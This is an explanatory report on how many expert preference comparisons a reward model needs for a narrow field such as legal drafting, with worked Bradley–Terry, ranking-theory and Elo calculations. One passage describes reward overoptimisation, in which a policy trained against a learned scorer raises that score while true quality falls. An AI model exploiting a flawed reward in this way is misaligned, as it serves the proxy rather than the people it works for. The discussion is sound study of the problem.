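# How much preference data a narrow-domain reward model needs

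## What does a reward model learn from comparisons, and what would count as enough?

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, a number that should be higher for better answers. Developers use reward models where people can recognise quality more easily than they can define it. Nobody has a formula for a good legal pleading, for example, but a lawyer can usually pick the better of two. Each such choice between two answers to the same prompt is a *comparison*. Training adjusts the scores until the answers people chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. Developers can then use the reward model in place of human judges, either to select the best of a system's answers or to supply the signal that trains the system, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

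Comparisons can be expensive. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, treats a contract of about $500,000 with a data vendor as small. The amounts used span five orders of magnitude. *JudgePanel* (2026) suggests 200 to 500 labelled examples for adapting a generative judge (a language model that compares or grades answers in words) to a new field. Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of general-purpose reward models, learned from 26 million comparisons, according to *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026). Where in that range a team should aim for a reward model in one specialised field depends on what it wants the model to do.

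### From an expert's choice to a trained scorer

An assistant that drafts documents for criminal lawyers might be given a case file and told to write the defence pleading. The *policy*, meaning the language model whose outputs the developers want to improve, writes two drafts. An expert picks draft A, which answers the disputed evidence, over draft B, which reads more smoothly but leaves out a mitigating circumstance. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a test set of 1,331 comparisons for reward models in Chinese law, includes drafting tasks like this.

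Experts need a common standard for comparing answers, so Huang and colleagues had legal annotators write a *rubric* for each task, a list of the criteria a sound answer must meet. Even so, a second blind judgement on a sample of the pairs matched the first only about 80% of the time.

The scorer itself starts life as an ordinary language model. As Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, explains, developers usually add one small layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of the text into a single number. Prompt and draft go in, and a score $r(x, y)$ comes out for draft $y$ on prompt $x$. The link between scores and choices comes from a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the probability of preferring A to B is

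$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}.$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by $e^{r(x,A)}$ gives the second, which is the logistic function $\sigma$ applied to the score difference. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the model predicts that an expert will choose A about 73% of the time.

Training compares this prediction with what the expert did. For a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the loss is

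$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big),$$

averaged over all comparisons. The loss is small when the scores already favour the expert's choice and grows steadily when they favour the other draft:

| Score gap | Predicted chance that the expert picks the higher-scoring draft | Loss if the expert does | Loss if the expert picks the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
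| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Each training step raises the score of the response the expert preferred relative to the other, by an amount proportional to the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome. A comparison that the model already predicts correctly with 95% confidence therefore changes it little.

One comparison also doesn't record the expert's reasons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives a medical case in which a rater prefers a cautious answer to a shorter one that omits a caveat. The label doesn't show how much the rater valued caution and how much they valued brevity. In the legal example, the expert may have chosen A for its treatment of the evidence or for the mitigating circumstance. The basic reason quantity matters is that only further comparisons, in which those two features don't occur together, can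 separate the explanations.

### What more comparisons cannot settle

Scores of 2 and 1 predict the same choices as scores of 102 and 101. More generally, Zhao shows that one can add any quantity $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt, and it cancels:

$$[r(x,A) + c(x)] - [r(x,B) + c(x)] = r(x,A) - r(x,B).$$

Comparisons within a prompt thus identify only the score differences within that prompt. A pleading that scores 4 is not necessarily better than an indictment that scores 2 on another prompt. There is also no score that means "fit to file", because an expert who preferred one draft may have thought both were unusable.

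Collecting more of the same data does not determine the reward's zero point. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions can fit even infinite data equally well. Developers can set the zero point by convention, or ask experts to compare answers to different prompts, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) propose in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. They don't need a zero point to choose among drafts of the same pleading.

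The single scale is a stronger assumption. It rules out cycles, in which experts prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In exchange, it lets every comparison that involves a draft inform that draft's score. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compares this with learning each pair separately. For $K$ answers and the same annotation budget, the guaranteed limit on the error is larger by a factor of order $\sqrt{K}$ without the shared scale, so roughly ten times larger for 100 answers. (These are worst-case limits, and actual errors may differ less.)

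When experts' choices do not fit a single scale, training finds the closest Bradley–Terry approximation, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove this in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* and check it on 16 artificial items. After 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when the choices obeyed the Bradley–Terry model and 6.6 when they did not. More data would not remove most of that difference, because it comes from the model's misfit to the choices.

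### From scores to a better policy

The simplest way to use the scorer is *best-of-N*, which means drawing N answers from the policy and keeping the one with the highest score. Huang and colleagues tried this with N = 4 and a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on two Chinese legal benchmarks. The model averaged 51.0 points with a single answer. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the selector, the average rose to 54.3, and with the weakest of the ten selectors it fell to 50.9. They used only 50 questions from each benchmark, so the drop could be noise, but selection with a poor scorer clearly did not help.

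Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes drafts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring drafts more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which they measure by the *KL divergence*: the average, over drafts from the new policy, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. It is zero when the two policies are identical. The objective is

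$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\pi$ is the new policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting one, and $\beta$ the price of movement. Zhao derives the ideal solution, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, a score gap of 1 multiplies the odds of A against B by about 2.7.

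Best-of-N depends only on the *reward ordering*, the ranking of answers from best to worst that the scores imply. Changing the scores without changing their order selects the same answer. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, so the reward model must get those right too.

Both methods select for high scores, and some high scores are mistakes. *Overoptimisation* means optimising the learned reward so far that true quality stops improving or gets worse. Measuring it with human judges would take an enormous number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a *gold reward model*, a large fixed model whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimised policies against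 the smaller models while tracking the gold score. The gold score rose at first, then fell while the learned score kept rising.

The set-up is not fully realistic because the gold model always labels the answer it scores higher as the better one, whereas lawyers disagree with one another and with themselves.

### Three meanings of "enough"

A law firm deciding which of ten drafting systems to buy needs to *rank a fixed list*, and it has enough comparisons once the order of the ten stops changing. Public chatbot leaderboards also rank a fixed list. Sun and colleagues cite one with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 for each model. Scores from this kind of ranking apply only to the systems compared, so the firm could not use them to judge an eleventh.

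A reward model has to predict comparisons between new drafts, written after the experts did their work. Each draft in the training data typically appears in only one comparison, so $N$ drafts come with $N/2$ comparisons, too few to estimate a separate score for each draft. As *ResponseRank* (2025) notes, training instead estimates a function that computes scores from features of the text, and what it learns about one draft carries over to similar ones. The usual measure of success is *held-out pairwise accuracy*, the share of comparisons kept out of training in which the model scores the expert's choice higher. Plotting performance against the number of training comparisons gives a *learning curve*, and one sense of "enough" is the point where that curve flattens.

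The firm that builds the assistant cares instead about whether the reward model *produces a better policy*, one whose drafts experts prefer after selection or training. High accuracy on ordinary pairs does not guarantee this. Suppose one draft in a hundred cites an invented precedent, and the reward model scores such drafts above all others but ranks every other pair correctly. Only about 2% of random pairs contain such a draft, so held-out accuracy is about 98%. Best-of-4 selection will pick a draft with an invented precedent about 4% of the time. Best-of-100 will pick one 63% of the time, the chance that at least one of the hundred drafts contains an invented precedent. The harm therefore grows with the strength of the optimisation, even though the reward model's held-out accuracy is unchanged.

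The remedy is better *coverage*, which is how well the training comparisons represent the answers that the policy will produce. Coverage can worsen during training because the policy's answers change as it improves. Lambert therefore stresses *on-policy* data, which strictly means answers from the current policy. In practice, developers often settle for answers from a recent, related model.

### Why a narrow field could need fewer comparisons, or more

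In this report, a domain is narrow if it has few kinds of prompts, its practitioners share criteria for quality, and few people can apply them competently.

A reward model for a narrow domain may need less data for two reasons. If nearly every prompt asks for a defence pleading, the comparisons will closely resemble the drafts the model later has to score. If lawyers agree on what a pleading must contain, their judgements will all support the same scoring rule. *GRAM* (2025) reports that on one task, summarisation, a general-purpose reward model trained on 3,000 further comparisons performed about as well as a reward model trained on 92,000. But language models are trained on a great many summaries, and this advantage may be much smaller for sentencing law.

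However, a domain with few kinds of prompt can still allow a vast range of answers. The drafting prompts that Huang and colleagues collected are on average 27 times as long as their questions about legal knowledge, and a long document leaves room for many errors. A pleading that cites the wrong article may differ from a correct one by only a digit or two, and a general preference for clear and complete prose is not enough to distinguish them. Even law may be too broad to count as one domain. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, trained on 940 comparisons that included reasoning about the criminal law of Victoria, Australia, and there is no reason to expect those judgements to hold for a Chinese indictment.

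A shortage of experts limits how many comparisons a project can obtain, without changing how many it statistically needs. Hiring cheaper, non-expert raters may not solve this. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) reports that existing reward models often outperform such raters already, in which case only the best annotations can improve the models.

### What to count

A thousand comparisons can describe very different datasets:

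| Design | Comparisons | Prompts | Distinct answers | Judgements per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair for each prompt | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1 |
| Five answers for each prompt, every pair judged | 1,000 | 100 | 500 | 1 |
| One pair for each prompt, five experts on each | 1,000 | 200 | 400 | 5 |

The top design covers the most case files. The middle one covers a tenth as many, but it shows in detail how quality varies within each prompt.

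Ouyang, Wu and colleagues trained the reward model for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on 33,000 prompts (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Labellers ranked between four and nine answers at a time. Four answers make 6 pairs and nine make 36, so the same prompts could yield from about 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. Those comparisons overlap heavily, because the eight neighbouring pairs in a ranking of nine answers determine the other 28. When the team shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in each training step stopped the overfitting and improved accuracy on held-out data.

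Repeat judgements of the same pair help estimate how much better one draft is than the other. A single verdict for draft A gives only the direction of the gap between their scores. If four out of five experts choose A, the Bradley–Terry formula converts that 80% into an estimated gap of about 1.4, though five votes give only a rough estimate. The extra votes also show the firm which questions its own lawyers dispute. They don't improve coverage, because they add no new drafts or cases.

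## How many comparisons does it take to rank a fixed list?

In the classical version of the problem, each item on a fixed list has an unknown score, and what judges learn about one item's features does not help them score another. A law firm ranking 50 drafts of the same pleading faces this problem if it records which draft won each comparison and ignores the text. Statisticians know how many comparisons the ranking requires to within a constant factor. The number depends heavily on how close the drafts are in quality and on which pairs the firm compares.

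### Settling one pair

Suppose that 60% of experts would choose draft A over draft B. The firm asks $m$ experts and follows the majority. The number who choose A has mean $mp$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{mp(1-p)}$, with $p = 0.6$. By the normal approximation, the majority is right 95% of the time once that mean lies 1.645 standard deviations above $m/2$, which gives

$$m \approx \frac{1.645^2\, p(1-p)}{(p - \tfrac{1}{2})^2}.$$

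A 60:40 split takes about 65 judgements and a 55:45 split about 270. An 80:20 split takes five, while 51:49 takes nearly 6,800. On the Bradley–Terry scale, 60:40 is a score gap of 0.41 and 55:45 a gap of 0.20, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of judgements required.

The firm needs fewer judgements if it stops early. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, analyse a rule that collects judgements on a pair until one item leads by a fixed number of votes. With a 60:40 split and a 5% risk of error, the required lead is eight votes, which takes at most 40 judgements on average. At 55:45, the lead is 15 votes and the average is at most 150. But the firm needs a good estimate of the split beforehand to set the right lead.

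Even 40 judgements is a lot for one pair, and 50 drafts make 1,225 pairs. But comparing draft A with a third draft also helps to rank A relative to draft B.

### Which pairs to compare

Under the Bradley–Terry model, one comparison gives $p(1-p)$ of information about the score gap between two drafts, where $p$ is the probability that the first draft is preferred. After $m$ comparisons, the estimated gap has a variance of about $1/(m\,p(1-p))$. The information peaks at 0.25 for an even split and falls slowly at first as the split becomes less even. Kimbell (2021) notes in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* that a pairing with odds of 2:1 retains about 90% of the maximum. A 95:5 pairing retains only 19%.

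This is consistent with the vote counts above, where evenly matched pairs needed the most votes. A comparison between two close drafts gives the most information about the size of the gap, but a small gap must be estimated very precisely before its direction is clear.

The comparisons also have to link the drafts together. If the list falls into two groups and no draft in one is ever compared with a draft in the other, the data give no basis for ranking one group against the other. Chen and Suh (2015), in *Spectral MLE*, credit this observation to Ford (1957). Ford's full condition for finite, unique Bradley–Terry scores is stricter. However one divides the list in two, each part must contain a draft that beat some draft in the other part. A draft that won all its comparisons violates this condition, and its best estimate is infinite because raising its score always improves the fit. Software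 usually avoids this by penalizing extreme scores.

With careful planning, 49 comparisons are enough to link 50 drafts. Random pairing is less efficient. After 100 random comparisons, almost one draft on average has still not been compared with any other. A typical reward-model dataset, with one pair for each prompt, does not come close to linking all its responses.

Linked designs still differ greatly in efficiency. In a *round-robin*, the firm compares every draft with every other; in a *star*, it compares each draft only with one reference draft; and in a *chain*, it lines the drafts up and compares only neighbours. Each design below uses 1,225 comparisons on 50 drafts. The errors are in units of the Bradley–Terry score and assume drafts of nearly equal quality, so that every comparison contributes the full 0.25.

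| Design | Use of the 1,225 comparisons | Average squared error per draft | Typical error in the gap between the two drafts farthest apart in the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-robin | Each of 1,225 pairs once | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| Star | Each of 49 drafts meets the reference 25 times | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| Chain | Each of 49 neighbouring pairs 25 times | 1.33 | 2.8 |

The round-robin compares each pair of drafts only once, but it estimates every gap as precisely as 25 direct comparisons would. The extra precision comes from indirect comparisons. Drafts A and B are each compared with the other 48 drafts, and each of those 48 gives an indirect estimate of the gap between A and B. The errors of two comparisons add up in an indirect estimate, so it provides half as much precision as a direct comparison. The 48 indirect estimates are therefore equivalent to 24 direct comparisons, which, added to the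 one actual direct comparison, makes 25.

The chain, by contrast, has only one route between any two drafts. Each neighbouring gap has a typical error of 0.4, and the gap between the first and last drafts is the sum of 49 such estimates, so its typical error is $0.4 \times \sqrt{49} = 2.8$. An error of that size can make an even match look like 94:6.

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) prove more generally, in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, that for $n$ items and $N$ comparisons, no design can bring the worst-case average squared error per item below the order of $n/N$, and that round-robins and stars achieve that order. The number of comparisons must therefore grow in proportion to the number of items to keep the error constant. For a chain, they prove that the average error lies between the orders of $n^2/N$ and $n^3/N$. The calculation for nearly equal drafts matches the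 lower order, since a chain needs $(n+1)/3$ times as many comparisons as a round-robin for the same accuracy, or 17 times as many for 50 drafts. Round-robins and stars also had the lowest errors in the paper's simulations.

The practical danger is a bottleneck, where too few comparisons link two groups of drafts. Suppose two offices of the firm each run a round-robin on 25 drafts, and only one pair contains a draft from each office. If the firm spreads its 1,225 comparisons evenly over all the pairs, that pair gets only about two. The estimated gap between the two offices' drafts then has a typical error of about 1.4, however well each office ranks its own.

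A full round-robin isn't necessary to avoid this. Shah and colleagues recommend sparse designs called expanders, in which each item is compared with only a few others but the graph doesn't depend on a small set of pairs to stay connected. Random pairing with an equal number of comparisons per item usually comes close.

The star is riskier than it looks from its numbers, because it relies on the Bradley–Terry formula to predict, from two drafts' results against the reference, how they would compare with each other. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) drops that formula and assumes only that the items have a consistent order. Under this weaker assumption, even unlimited data from a linked design cannot guarantee accurate estimates if a large share of the items are never compared with one another.

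Shah and colleagues show that asking experts to pick the best of a handful of items, or to give each item a numerical score, changes the constant in front of $n/N$ but not the scaling. A firm could therefore choose between comparisons and scores based on which its lawyers can give with less noise.

### The whole order, or only the top

Small errors in the scores do not guarantee a correct order. An ordinary sorting algorithm with error-free answers needs about $n \log_2 n$ comparisons, or 282 for 50 items. Gu and Xu work out how much noise adds when every answer is wrong with the same probability $q$, independently each time. For long lists, the number of comparisons required is

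$$\left(\frac{1}{I(q)} + \frac{1}{(1-2q)\log_2\frac{1-q}{q}}\right) n \log_2 n,$$

where $I(q) = 1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$ is the number of bits of information in one noisy answer. The first term reflects the size of the task: writing down an order takes about $n \log_2 n$ bits. The second reflects the cost of checking. Even someone who already had the right order would have to confirm each neighbouring pair with an error rate below about $1/n$.

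With a 10% error rate, the bracket is about 2.3, so ranking 50 items takes roughly 640 comparisons. With a 40% error rate, the bracket is about 43, and the ranking takes roughly 12,000. The formula is exact only in the limit, so these figures for 50 items are rough. In Huang and colleagues' legal data, repeat judgements agree 80% of the time, which corresponds to an error rate of about 11% if the two judgements err independently.

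A simpler method would repeat every comparison about $\log n$ times inside an ordinary sorting algorithm, using on the order of $n \log^2 n$ comparisons in total. Gu and Xu avoid the extra $\log n$ factor by accepting some uncertainty at first. Their algorithm sorts a small random sample of items, uses a noisy binary search to place each remaining item roughly between two of them, and only then sorts each small group with high confidence.

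The assumption that errors in repeated comparisons are independent is a strong one. A lawyer who prefers the wrong draft today will probably prefer it again tomorrow, so asking the same person twice adds little information. In the extreme case, where the algorithm can compare each pair only once, no method can reliably recover the exact order of a long list of $n$ items at any fixed error rate above zero. However, if the error rate is below 1 in 16, one method places every item within $O(\log n)$ places of its true position.

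The constant error rate is also unrealistic, because experts find close drafts harder to separate than distant ones. Chen and Suh study the Bradley–Terry case, in which the gaps matter, and ask how many randomly chosen comparisons it takes to identify the top $K$ items. They write $w_i$ for the exponential of item $i$'s score and measure the gap at the cut-off by

$$\Delta_K = \frac{w_K - w_{K+1}}{w_{\max}}.$$

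Finding the top $K$ of $n$ items takes on the order of $n \log n / \Delta_K^2$ comparisons, where $\Delta_K$ is the gap between the scores of the items ranked $K$ and $K+1$. Only this gap matters, because the order within the top group is irrelevant. Doubling it cuts the number of comparisons by a factor of four. *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-$K$ Ranking* (2017) proves that ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting, with a mild penalty on large scores, needs only this many comparisons, up to a constant factor, so no special algorithm is necessary.

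A complete ranking takes many more comparisons, because every gap between neighbouring items has to be large enough to detect. The normalised gaps add up to at most 1, so with $n$ items the smallest is at most $1/(n-1)$. Substituting that into Chen and Suh's formula gives a number of comparisons of order $n^3 \log n$. Doubling the length of the list multiplies that number by more than eight.

The firm may not care which of two nearly identical drafts comes first. *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues, 2017) allows for this by accepting any item that the true best would beat with probability at most $\tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$, with a failure rate of $\delta$. Its method is a knockout tournament that repeats each match, more often in later rounds, when fewer items remain. This takes on the order of $(n/\varepsilon^2)\log(1/\delta)$ comparisons,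 which is within a constant factor of the best possible. A full ranking in which every misplaced pair is nearly even takes on the order of $n \log n / \varepsilon^2$ comparisons, apart from a very slowly growing factor.

These results hold without the full Bradley–Terry model, but they assume that preferences are consistent. A draft's advantage over a lower-ranked draft must be at least as large as its advantage over any draft ranked between them, and no larger than the sum of the advantages at each step from one to the other. Without restrictions of this kind, the number of comparisons needed rises to the order of $n^2$, as does the number of pairs.

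The constants in these formulas can be enormous, so the formulas are a poor guide to how many comparisons a firm should plan for. With 64 items, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the first round of the knockout alone allows for about 165,000 comparisons, though the algorithm would stop sooner on clear matches.

### Fifty drafts

Suppose a firm has 50 drafts whose true scores are evenly spaced from −2 to 2. Experts would prefer the best draft to the worst 98% of the time. Neighbouring drafts differ by only 0.08, so experts would prefer the better one 52% of the time. The firm collects 500 comparisons by pairing drafts at random, so each draft appears in 20 comparisons on average.

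The typical error in a draft's score is then about 0.55. This is somewhat worse than we would predict from the figures for nearly equal drafts, because many random pairs are mismatched and provide less information. The estimated scores would put about 86% of all pairs in the right order. The figure is 98% for drafts 20 places apart, 85% for drafts ten places apart, and only 54% for neighbours, little better than chance. With 5,000 comparisons, about 95% of all pairs would be in the right order, but still only 63% of neighbouring pairs.

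Finding the single best draft takes many judgements for the same reason. A majority vote between the top two needs about 1,600 judgements to be right 95% of the time. Settling all 49 neighbouring pairs this way would take about 80,000 judgements, and the whole order would still be correct less than one time in ten, because each pair has a 5% chance of error.

If the firm will accept any draft that loses to the best one no more than 60% of the time, any of the top five will do. The best draft would beat the sixth-best almost exactly 60% of the time, and it takes about 65 direct judgements to establish which of the two is better. I am therefore sceptical of any claim about "the number of comparisons needed to rank 50 items" that leaves out how large a mistake is acceptable.

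### Evidence from marking exam scripts

Education researchers have tested the classical method on real judges. In *comparative judgement*, assessors see two pieces of student work, pick the better one, and move on to another pair. The researchers then fit the Bradley–Terry model to the results. They usually report *scale separation reliability* (SSR), the estimated share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between scripts:

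$$\mathrm{SSR} = \frac{SD^2 - MSE}{SD^2},$$

where $SD^2$ is the variance of the estimated scores and $MSE$ is their average squared standard error. A value of 0.7 is the traditional minimum.

Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, reanalysed 101 datasets, about three-quarters of them from education. They cite an earlier guideline, based on 49 education assessments, of 10 to 14 comparisons per script for a reliability of 0.70 and 26 to 37 for 0.90. Each comparison involves two scripts, so 50 scripts would need 250 to 350 comparisons for 0.70 and 650 to 925 for 0.90. They themselves recommend 20 comparisons per script, or ten times as many comparisons as scripts, with a target scale separation reliability (SSR) of at least 0.8.

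Theory and practice agree fairly well. For the 50 evenly spaced drafts, the same calculation that gave the error of 0.55 predicts a reliability of about 0.69 with 250 comparisons, 0.82 with 500 and 0.89 with 925. A ranking with a reliability of 0.82 barely separates neighbours, so it is good enough for sorting scripts into broad bands but not for choosing between the top two.

The rule of thumb also depends on judges broadly agreeing. Among the 64 datasets that Kinnear and colleagues knew to be non-adaptive (earlier results did not influence the choice of pairs), the number of comparisons per item explained only 28% of the variation in SSR. Three datasets had an SSR below 0.8 despite more than 100 comparisons per item. In all three, members of the public were comparing food (cold-brew coffee, ice cream and pizza). More comparisons cannot produce a shared ranking if people's tastes differ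 too much for one to exist.

A more direct check is to split the assessors into two groups at random, fit scores to each group's judgements, and correlate the two sets of scores. Kinnear and colleagues did this repeatedly for each non-adaptive dataset. When the SSR of one half exceeded 0.8, the correlation between the halves exceeded 0.7 in 32 of 35 cases.

### When earlier results choose the next pair

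Close pairs carry the most information, so a program can estimate the scores as judging proceeds and match scripts whose scores seem close. Kimbell describes an early trial of this adaptive method on 357 design portfolios. The first four rounds paired portfolios with equal numbers of wins, as in a Swiss tournament. After that, the method aimed for pairs in which one portfolio had odds of about 2:1 of winning. The reported reliability was 0.95 after 28 judges had made 3,416 judgements, which is less than 6% of the possible pairs.

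Some of that precision may not have been real. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, simulated adaptive judging and obtained SSR values above 0.8 even from random data. A script that wins its first few comparisons by luck is then paired with other winners, so the model places it above scripts that already have high estimates. It is seldom compared with the low-scoring scripts that could expose the mistake. The estimated scores spread out, $SD^2$ grows, and the SSR formula counts the extra spread as real differences in quality.

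The distortion affects the scores as well as the reliability figure. According to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024), adaptive and Swiss pairing can greatly increase bias in the scores, which may change the order of the items, and the penalties that current software applies do not correct this bias.

Real assessments show the same pattern. In the data that Kinnear and colleagues collected, adaptive sessions had a mean SSR of 0.92, against 0.85 for non-adaptive sessions with a similar number of comparisons per item. Kimbell reports a more worrying case. Two panels judged the same International Baccalaureate essays adaptively, and the SSR was 0.95, but their rankings correlated at only 0.64. In two studies of mathematics work with the same software, the panels correlated at 0.86 and 0.87, so adaptive pairing doesn't always produce such low agreement between panels.

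The software's developers responded by making the pairing less aggressive. They now recommend a score gap of at least 1.5 between paired scripts and, at that gap, at least 15 rounds of judging before trusting the SSR. Bramley told Kimbell that these settings seemed sensible, but also asked whether adaptive pairing was worth the effort. At a gap of 1.5, the higher-scoring script should win about 82% of the time, and the comparison provides only 60% as much information as an even pairing. The safer settings therefore give up much of the theoretical advantage of adaptive pairing. Random pairing needs more rounds, but its reliability figure is much easier to trust.

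## How quickly do rating systems such as Elo settle?

The batch methods for ranking a fixed list use all the results at once. In 1959, the physicist Arpad Elo devised a rule for chess that instead updates both players' ratings after each game. With the usual form of this rule, ratings get close to the right values after some tens of games per player, but keep fluctuating however many games follow.

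### Three games by hand

Before A meets B, Elo's rule converts their ratings into an expected score for A:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

After a game between A and B, A's rating changes by $K(S_A - E_A)$, where $S_A$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $E_A$ is A's predicted probability of winning. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. The constant $K$ sets how far one game can move a rating. A player with a 400-point lead has predicted odds of 10 to 1 in favor of winning.

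Suppose a law firm rates three drafting systems this way, starting them all at 1500 with $K = 20$:

| Result | Winner's expected score | Points transferred | New ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.500 | 10.0 | A 1510.0, B 1490.0 |
| C beats A | 0.486 | 10.3 | C 1510.3, A 1499.7 |
| B beats C | 0.471 | 10.6 | B 1500.6, C 1499.7 |

Each system has one win and one loss, so a Bradley–Terry fit to the three results would rate them equal. Elo puts B slightly ahead because B won last.

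The expected score is the Bradley–Terry probability on a different scale. Dividing a rating by $s = 400/\ln 10 \approx 174$ gives a Bradley–Terry score $\theta$. If A wins, the slope of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to $\theta_A$ is $-(1 - E_A)$. A downhill step of size $\mu$ therefore raises $\theta_A$ by $\mu(1 - E_A)$, which is Elo's update with $K = s\mu$. This is *stochastic gradient descent*, which improves a fit using one randomly chosen example at a time. Reward models learn in much the same way. *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (Szczecinski, 2026) shows that Elo's update matches this method exactly only for the logistic curve. Elo's original version used the normal curve, which gives nearly the same ratings.

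### Speed against noise

Suppose A's rating is $d$ points too low and its opponents are correctly rated and about equally strong. The logistic curve has a slope of ¼ at an even match, so A gains about $Kd/(4s)$ points per game on average. With $K = 20$, each game removes about 3% of the remaining error, which falls to 37% of its starting value after $4s/K$ (about 35) games. Szczecinski's rule of thumb is to wait two to three times that long.

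But even a correctly rated player gains or loses about $K/2$ points in each game against an equal opponent. These random steps accumulate until the pull back towards the correct rating balances them, at a rating variance of about $sK/2$.

| $K$ | Games per player to settle | Typical error in a rating afterwards | Typical error in the gap between two players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 140–210 | 29 points | 42 points |
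| 20 | 70–105 | 42 points | 59 points |
| 60 | 23–35 | 72 points | 102 points |

In Szczecinski's simulations of 30 players, the variance was 1% above the formula's value for an average $K$ of 20 and 11% above it for $K = 60$.

More games do not reduce this noise. A batch Bradley–Terry fit to $m$ fairly even games per player has a variance of about $4s^2/m$, which equals Elo's $sK/2$ when $m = 8s/K$. For $K = 20$, that is about 70 games. Even after 10,000 games, an Elo rating is about as noisy as a batch fit to 70, because the older games have almost no weight left. Discarding old results makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline, but it wastes data about a draft that never changes.

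Even in sport, the noise in ratings is large compared with the gaps people care about. Szczecinski notes that neighbours in the top 20 of the chess world ranking in March 2026 were less than 20 points apart, too close to say confidently who was better. National football teams play so rarely that six years of matches were not enough for FIFA's Elo-based ranking to converge for most of them.

### What the proofs establish

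David Aldous proved that with a fixed $K$, ratings approach a unique *stationary distribution*, a stable pattern of fluctuation that does not depend on the starting ratings. In practice, the starting ratings can matter for a long time. In *Elo Ratings and the Sports Model* (2017), Aldous used simulations of players with changing strengths to question the widely repeated claim that 30 matches are enough for ratings to settle. The formula above supports his doubt, because with $K = 20$ about 42% of the initial error remains after 30 games.

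Cortez and Tossounian (2024), in *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems*, prove that Elo ratings approach their stationary distribution exponentially fast. They also show that for small $K$ the average error is at most of order $\sqrt{K}$, so dividing $K$ by four roughly halves the bound. Their constants get worse as the number of players grows, so the theorem doesn't give a practical estimate of how many games are needed. The ratings are also slightly biased. In their two-player simulation with a large $K$, the average ratings exaggerated the gap between the players.

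One remedy is to average each player's rating over time. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024) prove in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* that this average comes close to the true rating and, with well-connected pairings, is nearly as accurate as the best batch methods. Averaging removes the fluctuation but not the bias, so the firm would have to choose a smaller $K$ for a longer series of games.

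All these results assume that the pairings link every player. *A continuous model for ratings* (Jabin and Junca, 2014) studies what happens when the pairings may not do so, in the limit of very many players and a very small $K$, where the noise disappears. If any two players can meet, the ratings converge exponentially fast to the true strengths, apart from a shift shared by all players. If players meet only opponents with similar ratings, as in much online matchmaking, they can split into isolated groups. The rating differences within each group become correct, but each group's ratings can be shifted by a different amount. The ratings stop moving in both cases, so stability alone is not evidence of accuracy. However, isolated groups leave a visible gap in the distribution of ratings.

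### Glicko and TrueSkill

Elo with a fixed $K$ updates a newcomer's rating at the same rate as a veteran's. Glicko, a system by the statistician Mark Glickman, stores a *rating deviation* with each rating to measure the rating's uncertainty. TrueSkill, which Microsoft Research developed for the Xbox Live gaming service, stores a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each player. When $\sigma$ is large, a surprising result changes $\mu$ a lot, and $\sigma$ shrinks as results accumulate.

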